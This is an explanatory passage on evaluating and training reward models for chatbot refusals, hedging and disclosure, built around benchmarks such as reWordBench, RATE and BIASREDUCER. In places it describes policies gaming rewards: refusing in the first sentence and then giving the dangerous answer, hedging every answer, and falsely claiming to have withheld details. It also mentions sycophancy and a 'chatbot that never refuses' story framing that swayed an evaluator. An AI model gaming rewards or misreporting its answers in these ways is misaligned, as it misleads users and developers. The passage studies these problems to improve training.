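Re-engagement is therefore a poor measure of a refusal's value. It counts a user who stops chatting and rings her pharmacist as a loss, and a user who keeps trying to extract malware as a success. Kireyev himself warns against optimising for engagement alone.

Satisfaction has a similar flaw. Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred full compliance even when they were playing somebody with a harmful motive, and a rating from someone who wants malware doesn't account for the people it would harm. Public votes have the same bias. Kireyev cites Stefan Pasch's study of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' responses. The study found that refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36 to 8 per cent. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to discourage refusals whether or not they were justified.

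Both measures can still help a developer choose between refusals that protect other people equally well. If two refusals withhold the same dangerous details, the one that causes less distress is better in that respect. But neither measure shows whether the user understood that the chatbot was withholding something.

### Whether to tell users that help is missing

The main argument for smooth redirection is that it spares users the frustration of a blunt refusal and doesn't make harmless users feel accused. It may also avoid prompting determined users to try again, as many GPT-3.5 Turbo users did.

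Concealment is least likely to work on that kind of user, though. Somebody who asks for working malware can see that the response contains no code. The user on lisinopril asked because she doesn't know what a complete answer would include, so a vague response will mislead her more easily than it will mislead an expert with bad intentions.

When a chatbot leaves out details without saying so, users can't tell whether to look elsewhere. Suppose 100 people get vague answers about their medicines, and the answers all look alike. For 60 of them nothing more specific is known, and for the other 40 the chatbot is withholding details that a pharmacist would provide. If everyone calls a pharmacist, 60 of the calls will be wasted, and if nobody does, 40 people will miss information they needed. Adding "I've left out some details, which a pharmacist can give you" to the 40 incomplete answers would let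 those people know to call.

A chatbot can say openly that it is declining a request without being curt, judgemental or unhelpful, which are the main complaints about refusals. If somebody asks about self-harm, it could say that it's sorry they are in so much pain and that it won't describe methods, then keep talking with them and help them find support. The soft refusals in OpenAI's 2024 rules follow roughly this pattern.

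A developer can also measure openness and usefulness together. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of responses to harmful requests that both refuse and offer an alternative. It separately records how often the alternative contains something unsafe, so a model can't score well by refusing in its opening sentence and then presenting the dangerous answer as an alternative.

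A reward could encourage openness by subtracting a penalty from the safe-completion score whenever a response withholds help without saying so. Suppose raters give a partial answer 0.60 if it doesn't mention what it leaves out and 0.55 if it does. Without a penalty, training favours the answer that doesn't mention the omission. A penalty of 0.10 lowers that answer's score to 0.50, so training favours the answer that does.

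It is hard to detect when the penalty applies. A reward model that sees only the prompt and the final response can identify a vague answer about medicines, but it cannot always determine whether the policy left out details or had none to give. Penalising every vague answer that lacks a disclosure would teach the policy to claim that it was withholding details it never had.

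## Testing whether a reward responds to wording or to the act

A reward model might score a partial answer higher when it includes "I've left out some details" because the sentence admits an omission, or only because it makes the answer longer. To find out, a developer can change one thing about a response and see what happens to the score. The test can expose two errors:

- Oversensitivity: the score moves although only the wording changed. For example, a flat answer about ibuprofen loses half a point when "weaken" becomes "reduce".
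- Insensitivity: the score stays the same although the speech act changed in a way that matters to the user. For example, a wrong answer gets the same score with or without "I'm not sure, but I think".

Training that reduces oversensitivity can cause insensitivity.

### Changes that should leave the ranking alone

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models for oversensitivity. It starts from RewardBench, a standard test that gives a better and a worse response to each prompt, and measures how often a model scores the better one higher. It then alters the test items in 28 ways. Some alterations follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or translation into Spanish and back. The rest target code, mathematics or safety.

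Many of these changes affect quality a little. Stray quotation marks, for example, make any answer look worse. Wu and colleagues therefore require only that the better response still scores higher, not that the scores stay the same. They usually alter both responses in the same way.

They tested ten models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. These are some results for one of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B:

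| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | 91% | 89% |
| Replace a letter in 30 per cent of words | 91% | 85% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | 91% | 75% |
| Swap the answer formats of right and wrong mathematics solutions | 95% | 73% |
| Add the comment "bad" to each line of the better code and "good" to each line of the worse code | 93% | 22% |

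The mathematics result is a clear case of oversensitivity. In RewardBench, every right solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading, so a model can score well by recognising the format. The code result is less clear, because the comments also change what the response claims. A response that labels working code "bad" makes a false claim and deserves a lower score, but it should still score higher than faulty code labelled "good", and it usually didn't.

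The paraphrase result is also hard to interpret because some of the loss may come from the paraphraser, which could remove the flaw that made one response worse or the qualification that made the other better.

In the safety items that Wu and colleagues altered, the better response is a refusal. One alteration leaves both responses unchanged but puts the request inside a story about a chatbot that never refuses. This reduced one large evaluator's preference for the refusal from 91 to 8 per cent, while the Skywork model's fell only from 91 to 90.

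### Pulling the scores of paraphrases together

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to add a term to the reward model's training. They paraphrase each rated response y automatically to get ỹ, and minimise the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here s is the response's rating in the training data. The first part pulls the score towards the rating. The second pulls the scores of the two versions together, and α, which is 10 in the paper, determines how strongly.

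| Type of item | Ordinary training: original items | Ordinary training: altered items | With the added term: original items | With the added term: altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The term lowered accuracy on the original items in every category, but raised it on the altered items in every category except safety. Wu and colleagues suggest safety was an exception because the training data had no examples specifically about it. The improvement extended to alterations not used in training. Oddly, the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing itself hardly changed for harder chat and grew slightly for reasoning. When Wu and colleagues used the new reward model to choose a chatbot's responses or to train the chatbot, another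 language model preferred the results to those from ordinary training in up to 59 per cent of cases.

### How the remedy can erase a hedge

The added term assumes that a paraphrase deserves the same score as the original. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer about a drug, and raters give it 2 points if it is hedged and 0 if it is flat. Suppose also that the paraphraser always deletes the hedge. If h and f are the scores of the hedged and flat versions, training minimises

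(h − 2)² + f² + α(h − f)²

The minimum is where

h − f = 2/(1 + 2α)

With α = 10, the gap shrinks from 2 points to about 0.1. The reward model gives the hedged mistake about 1.05 and the flat one about 0.95, although the raters wanted them far apart. If the data had no rating for the flat version, only the added term would determine its reward, and the flat mistake would get the full 2 points.

Occasional paraphrasing failures also shrink the gap. If the paraphraser drops the hedge in a fraction q of cases, the gap becomes 2/(1 + 2qα). With α = 10, one failure in ten reduces the gap to 0.67, a third of what the raters wanted.

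The gap between flat and hedged versions of a right answer shrinks by the same factor. Hedging therefore still earns more reward below the same level of confidence, but hedging in the right places adds less reward, so the policy's starting habits matter more. The same problem arises if a paraphraser turns "You could try paracetamol" into "Take paracetamol", because the reward model is then trained to treat a suggestion and an instruction alike.

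Wu and colleagues did little to screen their paraphrases for such changes. They told the paraphrasing model, Llama-3-70B-instruct, to keep the style and make sure the meaning was "completely the same", but they didn't mention confidence or the difference between suggesting and instructing. They screened translated, transcribed and word-deleted texts with an automatic similarity measure, but the only screening they report for paraphrases is small-scale manual checks, after which they judged the paraphrases reasonable. They don't say how often a paraphrase dropped a hedge.

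In one of their own examples, the paraphraser dropped the claim that the animals are common. It turned "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins" into a sentence saying that the ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including those three. A similarity measure might fail to detect such changes too, since deleting one word turns "I'm not sure" into "I'm sure".

### Rewriting a response twice

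Comparing the average scores of hedged and flat answers can mislead a developer about how a reward model treats hedges, because the two groups may differ in accuracy. The policy discussed earlier got 56 of its 65 flat answers right and 14 of its 35 hedged ones. A reward model that gave every right answer 1 point and every wrong answer 0 would average 0.86 for the flat answers and 0.40 for the hedged ones. It would look strongly biased against hedges even though hedging had no effect on its scores.

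*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by having a language model rewrite each response to change a single attribute. But the model also changes things it wasn't asked to change. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos. RATE therefore rewrites the response a second time to restore the attribute, and compares the two rewrites instead of comparing the first with the original. Any side effect that appears in both rewrites cancels out.

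If the attribute is hedging, let Re(y, 0) be a rewrite of y without a hedge and Re(y, 1) a rewrite with one. For a response that was originally hedged, the estimated effect of the hedge is

r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

For a response that was originally flat, it is

r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average of these differences over all the responses is the estimated effect of hedging on the reward.

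Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Rewritten again to start with a vowel, the review still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. Over the whole set, RATE's estimate stayed close to zero as the researchers added more typos, while the simpler estimates became increasingly wrong.

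On real reward models, RATE found a much smaller effect of length than a comparison of averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long responses may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method.

RATE gives the right answer on average if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute. Hedging could easily break the first assumption. A rewriter asked to add doubt may also add "check with your pharmacist", so only the hedged version has the referral. The second rewrite may also change the degree of doubt, turning the original "It's possible that" into "probably".

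Even an accurate average can mislead. Suppose a hedge lowers a right answer's score by 0.3 and raises a wrong answer's score by 0.7. For the policy with 70 right and 30 wrong answers, the average effect is zero, even though the reward treats hedges sensibly. Reber and colleagues also calculate separate averages for responses that originally had the attribute and those that didn't. In this example, those averages would be +0.30 for the hedged answers and −0.16 for the flat ones. If the correct answers are known, a developer can also report separate averages for right and wrong answers.

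### Applying the method to hedging, advice and refusal

Reber and colleagues measured how length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment affect the scores that real reward models give. Measuring differences between speech acts would require a rewriter that holds more of each response fixed.

| Comparison | What the rewriter changes | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Flat or hedged | How strongly the response commits to a claim | The claim, including any "can" or "may" that reports variation, and any referral or disclaimer |
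| With or without advice | Whether the response recommends an action | The facts it gives and how confidently it states them |
| Open or silent withholding | Whether the response tells the user that it leaves something out | The help it gives, its tone and any suggestion of where else to look |

Rewriting advice as description changes the content, because the recommendation is part of the content. The developer can instead give the same facts in both versions and add "so don't take ibuprofen" to one. The difference in reward measures the value of adding the recommendation, which should depend on whether the user asked what to do.

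Turning a refusal into a full answer is harder still, because the rewriter has to supply information that the refusal doesn't contain. The score will then depend largely on how good that information is. It is easier to take a partial answer and add or remove "I've left out some details".

### Comparing reward models with people

RATE measures how a reward responds to an attribute, but not how it should respond. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses people's preferences as the standard. The researchers used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of responses that differ mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

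The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of comparisons overall. The rate was more than half for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15 per cent for lists. On average, the features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive correlation with a reward model's (0.36).

The study also shows that a reward model needs to do more than favour a feature as often as people do. The reward models chose flattering responses at a rate similar to people's, yet disagreed with the majority on about 40 per cent of the pairs. A reward model could likewise score the hedged version higher as often as people do, but for the wrong answers.

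The five features also affect different parts of a speech act. List formatting mostly changes the wording. Flattery adds an expressive act, such as praising the user's question, and vagueness removes content. In the researchers' example of added length, "improves cardiovascular health" becomes a longer phrase saying people "may experience" the improvement. The "may" either hedges the claim or changes it, so anyone who prefers the short version may be responding to more than length. Double rewriting can't cancel this effect if the "may" appears only in the longer version.

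To correct the reward models, the researchers added one feature at a time to rejected responses and trained the models on the new pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection. The same method would be risky for hedging, because adding hedges only to rejected responses would teach a reward model to penalise even warranted hedges.

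People's preferences are also an imperfect standard for hedging. If raters dislike hedges even on doubtful answers, a reward model that matches their ratings perfectly will also penalize those hedges. The comparison can show whether training exaggerated the raters' preferences, but not whether those preferences serve users.

### When hedging belongs on a list of biases

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, try to reduce the influence of seven attributes on reward scores: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, sycophancy, and hedging. They define the hedging bias as a preference related to cautious or uncertain language "independent of the underlying answer quality".

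Their method works on reward models that compute the score as w · h + b, where h is the response's activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For each attribute they find a direction C in which the activations tend to vary with that attribute, and replace w with

w′ = w − λ[(w · C)/(C · C)]C

The number λ sets the size of the correction. For this kind of reward model, the calculation is equivalent to removing a direction from the activation, as Fein and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues find the directions differently and, unlike Fein and colleagues, select corrections for each new dataset.

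The correction changes a score according to how far the response lies along the hedging direction. If a right answer and a wrong one lie equally far along it, their scores change by the same amount. Here is what that would do to a reward model that penalises every hedge, but right answers more heavily:

| Points added by the correction | Effect of hedging a right answer | Effect of hedging a wrong answer |
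|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | +0.6 |

In the first row, hedging never raises the reward. The middle row is close to what a user needs. In the last row, hedging doesn't lower the reward when the answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong, so the policy maximizes its reward by hedging every answer.

Hedging therefore belongs on the list if a reward model rewards or penalises hedges regardless of the evidence for the claim, but not if it favours hedging doubtful claims and stating well-supported ones flatly. This distinction is consistent with Liu and colleagues' definition, because whether a hedge fits the evidence is part of an answer's quality.

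However, their method may not be able to make this distinction for hedging. They trained the model's internal measure of the other six attributes on both controlled rewrites and natural differences between responses, but for hedging they used only natural differences. Since hedged answers are wrong more often, the direction they find may also contain information about correctness. To reduce this problem, they reject corrections that lower accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than 2 percentage points, but this check would miss a loss confined to hedges if few of those comparisons depend on hedging.

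Combining several corrections raised average accuracy across five reward models on all three of Liu and colleagues' tests:

- On RM-Bench-Hard, where the better response has the plainer style, accuracy rose by 8.3 points.
- On Arena-StyleConflict, which consists of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, it rose by 18.0 points.
- On JudgeBiasBench, which covers seven biases including one towards assertiveness, it rose by 6.9 points.

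These averages don't isolate the effect of correcting for hedging. One-sided tests can also reward overcorrection. A model that always chose the shorter response would score 100 per cent on Arena-StyleConflict. Likewise, a model that always penalised assertiveness would get full marks on a test where the more assertive response is always the worse one.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small policies with a corrected reward model. These policies were less verbose and less sycophantic than those trained with the original model, and their quality was similar or better. Those measures don't show whether a policy hedged when its answers were doubtful, which a user would need to know.

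### Labelling rewrites before equalising their scores

A developer can keep the benefits of Wu and colleagues' term by applying it only to force-preserving paraphrases. This takes five steps:

1. Show a person or a language model the prompt with one version of the response at a time, and have them label its content, kind of speech act and degree of commitment.
2. Compare the labels for the original and the rewrite.
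3. If all three match, train the reward model to give the two versions equal scores. If any differ, drop the added term for that pair.
4. Have raters score the versions with different labels separately. If the right answer is known, the developer can use Fein and colleagues' order for flat and hedged answers instead.
5. Test the finished reward model on new pairs of both kinds.

Showing the versions separately matters because a labeller who sees them together may assume that they mean the same thing. Here is how the labels would sort four rewrites of "I'm not sure, but I think ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on your blood pressure":

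| Rewrite | Content | Kind of act | Commitment | Require equal scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think ibuprofen can reduce lisinopril's effect on your blood pressure, but I'm not sure." | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
| "Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on your blood pressure." | Same | Same | Stronger | No |
| "I'm not sure, but I think ibuprofen always weakens lisinopril's effect on your blood pressure." | Different | Same | Same | No |
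| "Don't take ibuprofen while you're on lisinopril." | Different | Different | Different | No |

Matching labels don't guarantee information equivalence, so labellers should also flag rewrites that change how a fact is framed.

The final test needs both kinds of pairs because neither is informative alone. Suppose three reward models give these average changes in score:

| Reward model | Paraphrase with the same force | Hedge removed from a wrong answer |
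|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 up or down | 0.6 up or down |
| B | 0.1 up or down | 0.1 up or down |
| C | 0.1 up or down | 0.8 down |

Only model C responds to the act. Model A reacts to almost any rewording. Model B looks excellent if the developer tests only paraphrases, but it barely responds when a hedge is removed.

The procedure depends on reliable labels, and related evidence suggests that explicit features are easier to label than implied ones. Mu and colleagues' grader recognised an open refusal more reliably than a complete answer, and Flathers and colleagues' human coders had trouble telling a recommendation from a neutral mention. Neither result is about degrees of commitment, which may be harder to label because people interpret words like "possible" very differently.

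The earlier formula shows roughly how accurate the labels must be. With α = 10 and a paraphraser that drops one hedge in ten, the gap that raters wanted falls from 2 points to 0.67. If labellers catch nine out of ten of these failures, only one hedged answer in 100 gets a faulty paraphrase, and the gap recovers to 1.67. To keep 90 per cent of the gap, no more than about one hedged answer in 180 can get a faulty paraphrase. Reducing α to 1 relaxes this limit to about one in 18, but also weakens the protection against oversensitivity.

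Discarding a good paraphrase usually does less harm than keeping a bad one, because it only loses some training data. Labellers should therefore reject doubtful pairs. But if they find hedged answers hardest to label, they may reject most of those, and the reward model will stay oversensitive to their wording. The developer should check how many hedged pairs remain and write more by hand if there are too few.
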